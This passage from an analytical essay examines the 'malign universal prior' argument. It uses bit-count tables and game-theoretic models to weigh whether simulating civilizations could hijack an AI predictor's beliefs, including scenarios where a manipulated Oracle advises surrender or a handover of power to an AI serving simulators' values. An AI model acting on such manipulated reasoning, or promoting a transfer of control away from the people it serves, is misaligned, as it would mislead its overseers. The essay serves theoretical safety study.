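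| 38 (8 longer) | 5 | 43 | 8,192 to 1 for the direct program |
| 15 (15 shorter) | 20 | 35 | 32 to 1 for the direct program |
| 22 (8 shorter) | 20 | 42 | 4,096 to 1 for the direct program |

Cohen originally put the direct program ahead by 51 to 66 bits. If both sides may search, the result depends on whether a beacon is a few bits easier to define than an important decision, and on whether the search can ignore civilizations that don't attack. Neither man could settle this, because doing so would require writing actual programs for a specified machine.

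In the thread under Mikulik's clarification, Christiano had made a similar comparison, asking how many bits it would take to specify that people's predictions about a certain string, made with the universal prior, are very important. The description would have to refer to whichever version of the prior people use in the world that contains the string, because spelling out one version in full would take too many bits. He thought this description was probably longer than one that specifies an arbitrary feature life can control in a computationally rich universe. The second description also needs some extra bits, because the inhabitants will choose to control only a fraction of the features they could. He admitted that the comparison might go the other way.

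More generally, Cohen was suspicious of such accounts because whenever he objected that a civilization would not sensibly take some step, Christiano could answer that only a few bits are needed to single out the civilizations that do. Cohen argued that after enough of these corrections, the extra bits produce the behaviour and the civilization's own goals contribute little or nothing, so a program that stated the desired behaviour directly would be shorter. This objection is weaker against a search for beacons, which needs only one such correction.

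### The rule that connects physics to one observer

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of Filan's podcast, Kosoy explains why the attackers' hypothesis would seem more plausible than the truth. She says the attackers might save bits because the honest hypothesis needs a long bridge rule, a rule that translates the basic quantities of physics into one observer's data.

The laws of physics describe things such as quantum fields, not what a person will see after turning their head two degrees to the right. A physicist can call a theory simple and rely on common sense to translate it into observations, but a program that has to print an observer's data must include the translation. Kosoy thinks this translation may be far more complicated than the laws themselves.

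Attackers also need a bridge rule for reading their data, but they can put the data where the rule will be short. Kosoy's example is their universe's equivalent of electron spins, which can be described in terms of basic physics far more briefly than a camera's pixels. She suggests that this might save a hundred bits, which would multiply the attackers' weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. She offers the hundred bits as an illustration and doesn't derive it from any particular bridge rule.

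The attackers' hypothesis saves bits because it includes a reason for whose data it prints, which the honest hypothesis has to specify as an arbitrary fact. This saving corresponds to the question in her story about the Holy One.

She gives another example of how a reasoner of this kind can misjudge simplicity. If somebody throws a towel over an AI system's camera and every pixel goes black, the system might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. The system measures simplicity in terms of its own data, where "all pixels black" is a very short condition, so this hypothesis takes only a few extra bits. It sounds absurd to a physicist because a towel over one camera has no special place in physics.

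A lead of a hundred bits would also defeat some obvious safeguards. In a discussion of Kosoy's review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, another participant proposed an AI system that stops and asks for guidance when its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that a system that stopped for every tiny conflict would never do anything, while one that tolerated some conflict would follow the malign hypothesis because that hypothesis is so far ahead. For example, a system that ignored any hypothesis with a probability below one in a billion would ignore the true one if it were 100 bits behind.

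In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth notes that the universal prior gives no special preference to hypotheses in which a predictor inside the universe computes the predictions, even though anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. He thinks this lends the malign-prior argument some credence, but he still has many reservations.

The direct program complicates Kosoy's account because it also avoids a bridge rule for one specific camera. If 30 bits are enough to find important data wherever it occurs, the direct program saves about as many bits as the attackers do. But it needs a general way to recognize data in any universe it searches, which amounts to a bridge rule for every possible sensor. If that rule is long, Cohen's figure of 30 bits is too low, and only the attackers get the saving Kosoy describes.

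Kosoy's own remedy is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Alexander Appel. It changes hypotheses so that they describe the universe from the outside. An agent that knows its own source code looks for places in that universe where the code is running, and expects to observe the inputs that the code receives there. This search replaces the bridge rule, so the honest hypothesis no longer needs extra bits to specify one. Kosoy conjectures, but hasn't proved, that agents in the same universe would then reach the same conclusions from the same evidence, and that an AI system would not come to believe in simulators when its builders had no reason to.

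### Charlie Steiner's comparison

In a 2022 post listed on the index page *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner reached a similar conclusion about the honest hypothesis by different reasoning. He had expected the universal prior to be fairly harmless because the complicated worlds that might be targets far outnumber the simple worlds that could attack them. After roughly estimating the description lengths, he changed his mind, with about 85% confidence.

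His figures support Xu's point that a program for the whole universe can be shorter than one for the Earth alone. A person who receives 10 million bits per second for 80 years takes in about 10^16 bits. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, and he assumes that describing their state takes roughly that many bits. A program that began with a description of the Earth would therefore be vastly longer than one that stored everything the person saw. The laws of the universe may take only a few hundred bits, so the shortest honest program starts from those laws and then finds the observer.

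To find the observer, the program needs a rule that recognizes observers of this type and reads their data. Steiner estimates that a simple computer takes less than a few thousand bits to specify, while a human being has about 10^8 bits of functional DNA. The program also needs a number that picks out this observer from others of the same type, which he expects to be the longest part. A commenter objected that the observable universe contains only about 10^185 Planck volumes, which are tiny units of space, so about 615 bits are enough to specify any one of them. Steiner replied that this would be right in a classical universe, but in a quantum universe the program also has to specify a branch.

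The attackers' program has to specify their universe, a rule for reading their channel, and a target. Steiner thinks that the attackers' universe and the target's are about equally complex, and that the reading rules differ slightly in the attackers' favour. To choose the target, the program has to specify the target's universe and then one user of the universal prior within it.

We can write his comparison as a formula. Let U be the number of bits needed to specify the attackers' universe, A the number needed to pick the observer out of everyone of the same type, and B the number needed to pick the observer out of everyone who uses the universal prior. Both totals include the bits for the target's universe, so those cancel. If the reading rules are equally long, the attackers' hypothesis is shorter than the honest one by A − B − U bits.

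Steiner considers two extremes. If people in our universe use the universal prior only once, B is close to zero. He is confident that A is much larger than U, so attackers would control that one prediction. If every observer of the same type has used the prior, A and B are equal, the attackers are behind by U bits, and the prediction is probably safe. An exception is someone who stands out, such as the first person in a universe to find a way to compute the prior and use it for a momentous decision. Attackers can single that person out with few bits, especially if the person hasn't heard of the malign-prior argument and will predictably trust the answer.

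The difference A − B depends only on how rare users are among observers of the same type. The next table assumes that the attackers' universe takes 300 bits and that they save 100 bits on the reading rule, as Kosoy suggests.

| Observers for each user | A − B | Attackers' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | −200 bits |
| 1 million | 20 bits | −180 bits |
| 10^30 | 100 bits | −100 bits |
| 10^60 | 199 bits | −1 bit |
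| 10^90 | 299 bits | 99 bits |

On these figures, the attackers would win only if users were extraordinarily rare. Quantum branching doesn't make users rarer if people use the prior in a fixed fraction of the branches, because it then increases A and B by the same amount. Steiner's first case therefore requires a single use across all the branches, a much stronger condition than a single use in our own history. The attackers would do better than the table shows if they could choose a target without describing its whole universe. Christiano expects that they could, because he thinks fairly few predictions are worth influencing.

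The same commenter doubted that a universe with enough computing power could have a short description, because he expected its length to grow with the amount of accessible computation. Steiner answered with a short program that runs every other program. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on, so it eventually runs each program for any given number of steps. The commenter replied that this didn't solve the problem of access, because the attackers have to finish their computations before the channel starts reading.

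Another commenter claimed that people could greatly reduce the attackers' advantage by making many copies of the predictor. If the copies receive different data, each doubling of the number of users adds one bit to B, and with unlimited use the advantage disappears. If they receive the same data, the honest hypothesis needs fewer bits instead, because its program can read the data from any copy. In either case, a million copies narrow the gap by about 20 bits, and removing a 100-bit lead would take about 10^30. Copies with different data help only if they make important decisions, because attackers can ignore copies that answer trivial questions and concentrate on the original.

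Steiner still didn't think the problem was serious, because nobody has a machine that computes the universal prior. He thought practical approximations, such as neural networks, don't respond to programs they can't run. A reasoner could try to infer the attackers' desires by abstract argument, but he expected this to fail because beings in a simple universe need not have simple desires.

### Penalties for running time

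All these comparisons ignore running time. The speed prior penalizes a program that runs for T steps by log2(T) bits, which is about 399 bits for 10^120 steps. This is larger than any of the gaps between Cohen's point estimates, but the speed prior also penalizes the honest hypothesis heavily, so only the difference counts. Suppose the honest hypothesis runs for 10^120 steps and the attackers' program for 10^140, because it contains a long history of its own as well as a simulation of ours. The penalties are then 399 and 465 bits, so the attackers lose only 66 bits relative to the honest hypothesis. If Kosoy's saving of 100 bits is right, they remain 34 bits ahead.

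The penalty affects the direct program too. A program that searches many universes for important data has to compute them all until it finds some, so it may run as long as the attackers' program or longer. The penalty could therefore shift Cohen's comparison in favor of either program.

A logarithmic penalty on running time is also too weak to help programs that avoid computing a universe. By Steiner's figures, a program that began with the present state of the Earth would need about 10^51 bits, and one that stored a lifetime of data would need about 10^16. A running-time penalty that is 399 bits smaller is negligible next to either number.

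A much harsher penalty would leave both the attackers and the honest hypothesis without influence. If programs lost one bit per step, a program that ran for 10^120 steps would lose 10^120 bits, and a plain list of the data would outweigh it. Such a list fits everything the target has seen but doesn't help predict what comes next. A useful penalty has to preserve the influence of programs that find regularities in the data without computing a universe, and these will be less accurate than the honest hypothesis.

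Fast programs are not necessarily safe either. Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, that a program under pressure to run quickly may run slower programs inside it. For example, a quick way to classify images might be to search for a neural network that can do it, then use that network. Searching for a network that is also fast could take more time than it saves, so the fastest program overall may use a network that wastes some time. The network could use that time to pursue its own aims, including influence over the speed prior.

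Kosoy thinks the attack can work against speed priors for another reason. A sufficiently capable reasoner can estimate what kinds of civilization simple universes tend to produce without simulating any of them in detail, so it doesn't need the computing time that speed priors penalize. The honest hypothesis still needs its long bridge rule, because penalizing running time doesn't shorten it.

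## What changes when many civilizations attack

A civilization that outweighs the honest hypothesis and the direct program may still have to share influence over the target's beliefs with other attackers. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers the objection that their efforts would cancel out. Civilizations in different universes are unlikely to want the same things, so about as many should push any given decision one way as the other. Each can foresee this and decide not to attack, since an attack would achieve almost nothing. If a few attack anyway, their influences should still cancel.

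Attackers in different universes can't obstruct each other. Each writes to channels in its own universe, and a program that prints the target's data keeps its weight whatever the other programs print. The attackers conflict only over what the target believes, when their programs make different predictions.

Factions within one universe could fight over the same channel. A commenter on Xu's post argued that intelligent beings care most about whatever distinguishes them from their neighbours, so trying to control the output would more likely lead to an intergalactic war over what to write. Xu replied that such a war is unlikely because weight falls exponentially with complexity and because civilizations can trade without contact. His first reason applies to rivals in different universes, whose programs can differ greatly in length, but not to two factions in one universe that want the same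 channel. One of those factions may have won, though, or the two may have settled, long before anyone masters physics.

### Whether opposing influences cancel

Suppose the next bit decides between two policies and the honest hypothesis gives a 99% chance of a 1. Two attackers each have 500 times the honest hypothesis's weight, and one prints a 1 while the other prints a 0. The target then expects a 1 with probability (500 + 0.99)/1,001, or about 50%. Although the attackers have cancelled each other's influence, the target has lost nearly all the information it had about the decision.

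Neither attacker would want to withdraw from this stalemate. If the one that prints a 1 stopped, the target's expectation of a 1 would fall to about 0.2%.

With more attackers, the balance is rarely exact. If 100 attackers of equal weight each favour one of two sides at random, each side will typically have between 45 and 55. If those 100 are evenly split, one more attacker moves the prediction from 50% to 51/101, a gain of about half a percentage point. The benefit of joining shrinks as the number of attackers grows, but it stays above zero, and half a percentage point of control over a universe's future might still be worth the resources.

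In the comment that Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wei Dai also doubts that a target could rely on cancellation. He thinks a target surrounded by simulators would have to predict constant departures from its known physics, perhaps in many directions, and so would have a strong motive to work out how these departures are distributed instead of assuming that they sum to zero.

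Attackers may also care about different decisions. Xu suggests that, for any decision, very few universes might both be simple enough to have influence and contain anyone who cares about the result. Suppose 100 civilizations live in simple enough universes, and each cares about one decision in a thousand, chosen independently. Then about 90.5% of decisions attract no attackers, 9.1% attract one, and 0.5% attract two or more, so about nine in ten attackers would face no opposition.

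This separation is least likely for the decisions most worth attacking. A civilization that wants more music and one that wants more mathematics might ignore each other's preferred targets, but both would want to influence the goals chosen for a system that will control the entire future. Attackers who choose targets by the value of changing the decision will tend to choose the same ones.

The attackers' aims partly coincide on some decisions. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi says that all possible simulators would support a request for the target's civilization to hand power to an AI system that estimates how values are distributed among simulators and then serves those values. Ten attackers with incompatible ideas of a good universe would each prefer a tenth of the target's universe to none of it, so all ten would push for the handover.

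### When the simplest universe dominates

Opposing attackers cancel out only if their weights are similar. Xu thinks that, for a given version of the universal prior, one simple universe might have most of the influence because weight falls exponentially with complexity. If three attackers' programs are 60, 65 and 70 bits long, their weights are in the ratio 1,024 to 32 to 1, so the attacker with the shortest program holds about 97% of the combined weight. Even if the other two both oppose it, they barely change the target's belief.

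These lengths must include everything that distinguishes one attacker's program from another's, such as the output channel and the choice of target. An attacker whose universe is 5 bits simpler loses that advantage if its best channel takes 5 more bits to specify. The ranking also depends on the reference machine. Suppose one attacker's program takes 60 bits on one machine and 75 on another, while its rival's takes 75 and 60. Each outweighs the other by about 33,000 to 1 on the machine where its program is shorter, so each could attack targets that use that machine with almost no competition from the other.

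Dominance fails if many attackers have the same length, or if the number of attackers grows quickly with length. The table gives each group's share of the combined weight.

| Number of attackers at 60, 65 and 70 bits | Share at 60 bits | Share at 65 bits | Share at 70 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1, 8 and 64 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 1, 32 and 1,024 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 100, 1 and 1 | nearly 100% (1% each) | 0.03% | 0.001% |

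In the third case, the number of attackers doubles with each extra bit of program length, which exactly offsets the halving of each attacker's weight. This can't hold at every length, because the weights of all programs add up to at most 1, but it could hold over the range of lengths that matters.

Xu's 64-bit estimate for the starting pattern of a Game of Life universe suggests that ties in description length may be common. If one in a thousand of the 2^64 possible patterns led to intelligent life, about 1.8 × 10^16 universes would have the same laws and need equally long descriptions, and none would dominate. Their inhabitants would have evolved under the same physics, so their values might be more alike than those of civilizations chosen at random, but nobody knows by how much.

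Attackers might also increase their weight by conquest. Xu points out that a civilization that takes over a target's universe could use that universe to influence the prior again. He expects the exponential penalty to limit the gain in relative influence, and says the cumulative effect might be quite strong or might amount to nothing. The gain depends on how complex the attacker's universe is compared with the one it captures. An attacker at 60 bits that captures a universe at 65 bits adds only about 3% to its weight, while an attacker at 70 bits that captured the same universe would multiply its weight by 33. Conquest could therefore help a minor attacker catch up, provided it finds a target in a simpler universe whose reference machine happens to favour the attacker.

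### Taking turns by lottery

Xu proposes that if 100 universes have equal influence and different preferences, each should attack with 1% probability. Each would then expect to gain a hundredth of the resources at stake, which could be worth the effort if those resources are vast.

The proposal works less well if the civilizations draw independently. The chance that none of them acts on a given decision is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one acts is also about 37%, and the chance that two or more act is about 26%. If those who act divide the target's belief equally, each civilization expects about 0.63% of the control instead of 1%. A shared lottery that picks exactly one civilization for each decision avoids both the cases where none acts and the cases where several do.

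| Arrangement among 100 equal rivals | Expected cost to each | Expected share of control |
|---|---|---|
| All attack every decision | 100% of a full attack | 1% |
| Each draws separately with a 1% chance | 1% of a full attack | 0.63% |
| One shared draw picks the attacker | 1% of a full attack | 1% |

The middle row assumes that each civilization's program always produces the same draw for a given decision, for instance because the civilization computes the draw from the target's data. If the civilizations instead toss physical coins whose results depend on random bits in their programs, the prior contains both results of each toss. All 100 rivals then appear in the target's belief, each at a hundredth of its full weight. They oppose one another as before, though each still saves 99% of the expected cost.

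Attackers benefit more from a lottery with one winner than from splitting their influence if the target changes its decision only when one attacker controls most of its belief. A hundred opposed attackers who each control 1% of that belief might never change a decision, but a lottery would let each of them settle one decision in a hundred.

The civilizations can't watch a public draw, so they would need a rule that each could work out and apply alone. They might rank themselves by description length on the target's machine, then use a fixed calculation on the target's data to choose a number from 1 to 100. This requires every civilization to arrive at the same list, calculation and data. Some would also reject equal odds if their weights differ. An attacker who would win 97% of the target's belief in open competition has little reason to accept a one-in-three chance.

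Civilizations would also be tempted to cheat. Suppose 99 respect the shared lottery and the other attacks every time. The cheater has full control of the decision when it wins the draw and holds half of the target's belief when another civilization wins. Its expected share rises from 1% to 50.5%, though it uses a hundred times the resources. Xu thinks civilizations would resist the temptation for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. If all 100 reason alike and one decides to cheat, they all will. But civilizations that evolved under different physics might not reason alike, and the theory gives them much less reason to cooperate if their choices are only loosely related.

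### Bargains without contact

Attackers could also agree on how to use their influence. Xu mentions acausal trade, in which each party helps another because it predicts that the other will do the same for it, although neither can affect or observe the other. Civilizations in different universes that traded this way could push the target in a single direction.

Christiano similarly thinks it reasonably likely that competing civilizations would make bargains early in their histories to avoid wasting resources. In his 2021 story, a civilization that finds it has a large advantage over honest hypotheses realizes that its main competitors are other civilizations doing the same thing. Once they had bargained, they would use only enough resources to ensure that they collectively dominate the target's belief. In an earlier exchange, he said he would expect them to agree to use this influence in the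 service of compromise values, and acknowledged that this was a minority view.

A simple example shows what a compromise could gain. Two equally heavy attackers want to influence a choice among three policies.

| Policy | Value to the first attacker | Value to the second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 7 | 7 |

If two civilizations compete and each gets its favourite policy half the time, each expects a value of 5. If both promote Z, each gets 7, and neither has to use resources to outdo the other.

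To reach this agreement without contact, each attacker has to know that the other exists and roughly what it values. Both must also choose the same compromise, which is harder when several policies like Z divide the benefits differently. And each must have reason to believe that if it doesn't promote Z, the other won't either. Otherwise the first attacker would do better by promoting X while the second promoted Z.

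Wyeth lists this coordination among the obstacles to an attack. He thinks the attackers may struggle to reason about each other, since they can't compute the universal prior. A civilization that tries to predict its rival by simulation has to simulate the rival's attempt to simulate it, and both simulations might run forever. They could avoid this by reasoning about each other's policies in general terms, but then each would be less certain that the other would comply.

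Civilizations may find it easier to reach a bargain early, before they have worked out how short their descriptions are on various machines. A civilization at that stage doesn't know whether it will be the attacker at 60 bits or the one at 70, so it could accept terms that would look unattractive once it discovered that it carried the most weight. But it also knows less about the others, and it would have to keep its promise for billions of years after learning that it had made a bad deal.

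Bargains could also include the target. Xu expects that if a desperate humanity did use the universal prior to set the goals for its entire future, those goals would reflect the values of some simulated universe. He adds that they might include some fraction of human values if the arguments for acausal trade hold, but he does not estimate the fraction.

### What competition would cost

If attackers don't reach an agreement, competition could use up most of what they hope to gain. The economist Gordon Tullock devised a standard model of such contests with lobbying in mind. The model comes from outside the malign-prior debate and serves here only as an illustration.

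Suppose N equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each wins a share in proportion to its spending. A rival that spends x while the others spend Y in total has a net gain of

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

Suppose a civilization spends x on an attack worth V if it succeeds, and its rivals spend Y in total. Its expected net gain, Vx/(x + Y) − x, is largest when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If all N civilizations spend the same amount, then Y = (N − 1)x, so each spends V(N − 1)/N² and together they spend V(N − 1)/N.

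| Number of rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% |

A hundred rivals would therefore together spend 99% of the decision's value competing for it. A bargain that eliminated this spending would make each of them a hundred times better off.

The model is misleading when applied to the universal prior because using more resources hardly changes a universe's description length. A lobbyist can buy more influence with more money, but an attacker whose universe takes 65 bits to describe can't reduce that to 60, whatever resources it uses. Once it has written the target's data accurately to the best channels it can control, further effort achieves little. The attackers' shares of the target's belief therefore depend mostly on facts that were fixed before any of them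 evolved.

Copying is a partial exception, because weight rises in proportion to the number of copies, as the model assumes. But to match the weight of a rival at 60 bits, an attacker at 65 bits has to make 32 copies for each one the rival makes. The model can include this disadvantage by giving each unit of the stronger rival's spending *a* times the effect of its opponent's. Both then spend V × *a*/(1 + *a*)². With *a* = 32, each spends about 2.9% of the prize, and the stronger rival wins about 97% of it. Competition is therefore ruinous mainly among attackers of nearly equal weight, who also have the most to gain from a bargain.

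### Whether rivals deter each other from attacking

The critic who asked Christiano about awkward channels also doubted that the attack would be worth the computation. The critic argued that attackers would gain only a "pretty measly influence", because they would compete with many others who have opposing values and live in roughly equally simple universes.

Christiano replied that this doesn't work as a counterargument. If the prior is benign, few civilizations are manipulating it, so a new attacker would gain a lot of influence. If competition has already made attacks unrewarding, the prior is already malign. He agreed that competition limits manipulation, because returns fall as more civilizations join. But he thought attackers would hold a large majority of the probability by the time returns fell enough to make further attacks unrewarding. The critic accepted this.

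We can check the reply with a simple calculation. Suppose each attacker has r times the weight of the honest hypothesis, an attack costs C, and complete control of the decision is worth V. Suppose also that each attacker's gain is proportional to its own share of the target's belief, and that it gains nothing from the others' success. With n attackers, each gains V × r/(1 + nr). Civilizations keep joining until this falls to C, when the attackers' combined share is 1 − C/(rV).

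| Weight of each attacker relative to the honest hypothesis | Value of control divided by cost | Attackers at break-even | Combined share of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 1/1,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 99% |
| 1/1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1/1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

Christiano's reply holds in the first three rows, where control is worth far more than the resources an attack uses, even after allowing for the attackers' weight. In the last row, the first attacker would gain only about half the value of the resources it used, so nobody attacks and the prior stays benign. Rivalry can't keep the prior safe if a lone attack is very profitable, but the reply doesn't show that a lone attack is profitable.

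The calculation also assumes that enough civilizations can attack. In the third row, returns don't fall to break-even until 99,000 civilizations have joined. If only 50 could attack, all of them would find it worthwhile, but together they would hold less than 5% of the target's belief. The prior can therefore be benign even when the reward for attacking is large, provided few civilizations can attack.

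Attackers can't count their rivals, so each has to estimate how many others will attack, knowing that the others are making the same estimate. If too many expect little competition, they will all attack and lose resources. The few that attack will face little competition if too many others stay out because they expect many rivals.

The value of an attack also depends on how many reasoners still trust the universal prior. Xu considers a symmetrical situation in which humanity refuses to use the prior because it might be malign, and civilizations elsewhere do the same. No universe then relies on the prior, so nobody has a reason to influence it. He notes that the symmetry breaks if some civilizations don't recognize the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. For example, people in a universe with enormous computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation to the prior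 as soon as someone invents it. Christiano's point about attackers also makes the symmetry unstable. If everyone believed nobody was manipulating the prior, using it would seem safe, and the reward for manipulating it would return.

### Which way the attackers push

A target that can't identify a single attacker may still average over all the attackers it considers possible. Its prediction then shifts toward what the side with more weight in that average wants. Matolcsi's Oracle reasoned this way when it judged that the aliens' values were probably more common than humanity's among simulators, and it advised humanity to surrender territory.

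Even a small lean among the attackers can reverse the Oracle's advice. Suppose the honest hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the president will approve after a war and a 20% chance after a surrender. Attackers who favour the aliens show approval only after a surrender, and those who favour humanity show it only after a war. The table gives the share of the attackers' weight that must favour the aliens before the Oracle recommends surrender.

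| Attackers' share of the Oracle's belief | Proportion that must favour the aliens |
|---|---|
| 99% | 50.4% |
| 90% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 61.7% |
| 50% | 85% |
| Below about 41% | Even unanimity is not enough |

When attackers dominate the Oracle's belief, their influences have to cancel almost perfectly to leave the honest recommendation in place, but ordinary disagreement among them offers considerable protection when they hold half of that belief or less.

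"Common" here has to mean common by weight. A thousand civilizations at 70 bits have slightly less combined weight than one at 60 bits, so the unusual values of that one would narrowly prevail. Matolcsi's version gives more influence to simulators in large universes, because they can run more simulations, whereas the universal prior favours those in universes with short descriptions. The two could favour opposite choices in the same decision.

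A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that a reasoner can't learn anything about the attackers' values from the hypothesis that it is in a simulation, because that hypothesis is compatible with every possible observation. In a similar exchange under Matolcsi's post, a commenter added that computing power is useful for almost any goal, so a reasoner can infer almost nothing about what somebody wants from evidence that they are running simulations. The commenter expected that no amount of computation would change this in the general case.

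Matolcsi conceded that the Oracle's inference about common values was speculative. But he expected a superintelligent AI with a lot of computing power, which might run its own simulations, to learn at least something about how simulators' values are distributed, and he thought that would be enough. Another commenter argued that, without evidence, the simulators are as likely to want one thing as its opposite. Matolcsi replied by citing the proposal to hand power to an AI that serves simulators' values, which he said they would clearly prefer to a refusal.

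Wyeth replied that he had covered the objection implicitly when he listed coordination among the attackers' difficulties. If only one universe could attack, the universal prior would predict its values, although a real reasoner might struggle to work them out. If several could attack but failed to coordinate, their values might still have regularities that made them "push in a common direction".

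As the objection says, the bare idea of a simulation doesn't reveal anyone's goals. But the universal prior gives a definite weight to each program, and the inhabitants of each program do definite things, so their combined influence has a direction even if nobody can calculate it. Because simulations serve almost any goal, the simulators' values should resemble those of civilizations in general. Evolution probably favours some values over others, so the simulators' possible goals need not be equally likely.

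Estimating that direction for a particular decision is much harder. Another commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested the simulators might be humanity's descendants, who had won the war and were trying to counter the aliens' influence. They would be unusually interested in this decision, even if their universe took many bits to describe. An Oracle that gives attackers 99% of its belief would have to account for such possibilities accurately enough to tell a 50.3% lean from a 50.5% one. An error of even one percentage point could change its recommendation.

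## Whether the expected gain exceeds the cost

Attackers should go ahead only if they expect to gain more than they spend. None of the participants in the debate has published a formula for this, but the quantities they argue about fit into a simple one, which serves here only as an illustration. An attack pays when

r × s × K × v > c.

- r is the probability that the targets' beliefs about the attackers follow what the attackers really do.
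- s is the attackers' posterior share at each target.
- K is the number of targets.
- v is the value to the attackers of controlling one target's decision.
- c is the total cost of the attack.

The formula assumes that the attackers' gain rises in proportion to their share of each target's belief.

### A worked example

Suppose the attackers measure gains and costs as fractions of their civilization's total resources. Suppose also that controlling all their targets' decisions is worth as much to them as everything they own (K × v = 1), that r is 0.01, and that the attack uses one billionth of their resources. All three figures are invented. The expected gain then exceeds the cost if s is greater than one in 10 million, which is true unless the simulators trail their best rival by more than about 23 bits.

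Cohen's revised estimates put the attackers 51 bits behind the direct program, so they would expect to get back about one part in 225 million of the resources they used. In the most favourable case for a program that searches for beacons, they are 10 bits ahead. They would then hold 99.9% of each target's belief and expect to get back about 10 million times the resources they used.

The next table changes one of the three figures at a time.

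| r | K × v | c | Share needed | Longest trail at which the attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10^−9 | 10^−7 | 23 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 10^−9 | 10^−9 | 30 bits |
| 10^−6 | 1 | 10^−9 | 0.1% | 10 bits |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10^−9 | 10^−10 | 33 bits |
| 0.01 | 10^−6 | 10^−9 | 10% | 3 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10^−15 | 10^−13 | 43 bits |
| 10^−10 | 1 | 10^−9 | more than 100% | never pays |

A thousandfold change in r or c moves the threshold by about 10 bits. An attack that leads by 10 bits is worthwhile in every row but the last, while one that trails by 51 bits isn't worthwhile in any row. For the 51-bit case to be worthwhile with the original r and K × v, the attackers would have to use less than about four billionths of a billionth of their resources. The civilization in Christiano's story might put a billion billion years of work into the attempt, which would be a small enough fraction only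 if it had more than about 2 × 10^35 years of work to allocate.

Attackers who trail can't fix this by adding targets. If they divide the same weight among twice as many targets, their share at each halves and s × K stays the same. Attacking at random doesn't help either, because it lowers the expected gain and the expected cost by the same factor.

Attackers with a large lead can benefit from attacking with only a small probability. Take the last row of the table, where even complete control of the targets' beliefs is worth only a tenth of the cost, and suppose the attackers are 30 bits ahead. If they attack with a probability of one in a million, they still outweigh their best rival by about 1,000 to 1. Their expected gain hardly changes, while their expected cost falls to a hundred-thousandth of that gain. Christiano concludes that anyone who thinks the attackers are X bits simpler than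 the honest hypothesis, but that the honest hypothesis still wins, has to explain why they wouldn't attack even with a probability of 2^−X.

The policy works only if the civilization sticks to it. One time in a million, the draw will come up "attack," and the civilization must then spend all the resources the attack requires. If it would back out at that point, a target that reasons about it correctly will give the attack no weight.

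### The decision to attack is part of the bit count

The 51-bit trail already includes a guess about whether attacks are worth making, because Cohen allowed 20 of those bits for a civilization's decisions to imitate important data and to deceive. Civilizations would presumably make these decisions by comparing the gain with the cost, so using all 51 bits to show that an attack isn't worthwhile assumes part of the answer.

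Without those 20 bits, the gap is 31 bits. With the original figures, the expected gain from an attack would be about half a percent of its cost, so attacking would still not be worthwhile. This conclusion is at least consistent, because civilizations that reasoned this way would not attack.

The 20-bit difference can still determine whether an attack is worthwhile if the attack uses fewer resources. If it used a trillionth of the attackers' resources, the threshold would move to 33 bits. A civilization that assumed a 51-bit trail would expect to lose nearly all the resources it used, so it would not attack. If every civilization able to attack did so, the trail would be 31 bits and the attack would return almost five times the resources it used.

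Some of the 20 bits may have nothing to do with cost. If only one civilization in a thousand cares what happens in other universes, about 10 bits remain however little an attack costs, and the deficit is 41 bits. Cohen didn't separate this indifference from a judgment that the attack would fail.

### Why an imagined civilization would act

The value of r depends on how a target forms its beliefs. Christiano mostly considers targets that imagine the attackers without running their program. Attackers can influence such a target only if what it imagines about them depends on how they really behave.

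Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action that will cause the best results. An attacker that follows this theory keeps its resources, because nothing it does can cause anything in the target's universe. Under functional decision theory, the attacker treats its choice as the result of a line of reasoning that the target is also trying to follow. If the target follows it correctly, their results will agree, just as two unconnected calculators agree when given the same sum.

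Christiano considers whether this link is strong enough to give the attackers a reason to act. If only a small fraction of civilizations reason this way, the attackers' weight falls accordingly, and if none do, the argument fails. He expects many people to disagree mainly on this point, which is also close to his own main doubt. He described the comparison of bits as a "blow-out" in the attackers' favour, but was uncertain whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to attack. He thought this might depend on the kind of predictor the target uses and how much time it has to reason.

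If a target simulated the early history of many civilizations, those civilizations would have an ordinary causal reason to commit to attacking. Suppose a young civilization thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in such a test. A promise to attack would then have about a 1% chance of influencing a target, which corresponds to an r of 0.01. But the civilization would have to keep the promise long after the test. Once it has colonized its universe, it can tell that it isn't part of a short simulation of early history, and causal decision theory recommends breaking the promise. It therefore needs a way to bind its descendants for billions of years, or a decision theory that favours keeping such promises.

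If both sides try to predict each other by simulation, neither may ever finish. *Acausal normalcy* proposes a method that needs less computation, in which each agent writes out an argument or a formal proof about the other. Results related to Löb's theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, allow the two arguments to support each other without an endless chain of simulations. This makes a high value of r more plausible when each side knows the other's reasoning exactly, but attackers and targets would have to reconstruct that reasoning from general knowledge about civilizations.

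Christiano also mentions universes that contain reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that predict what programs will do, including programs that consult them. When a definite prediction would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. Such an oracle would let a target simulate attackers who are reasoning about the target.

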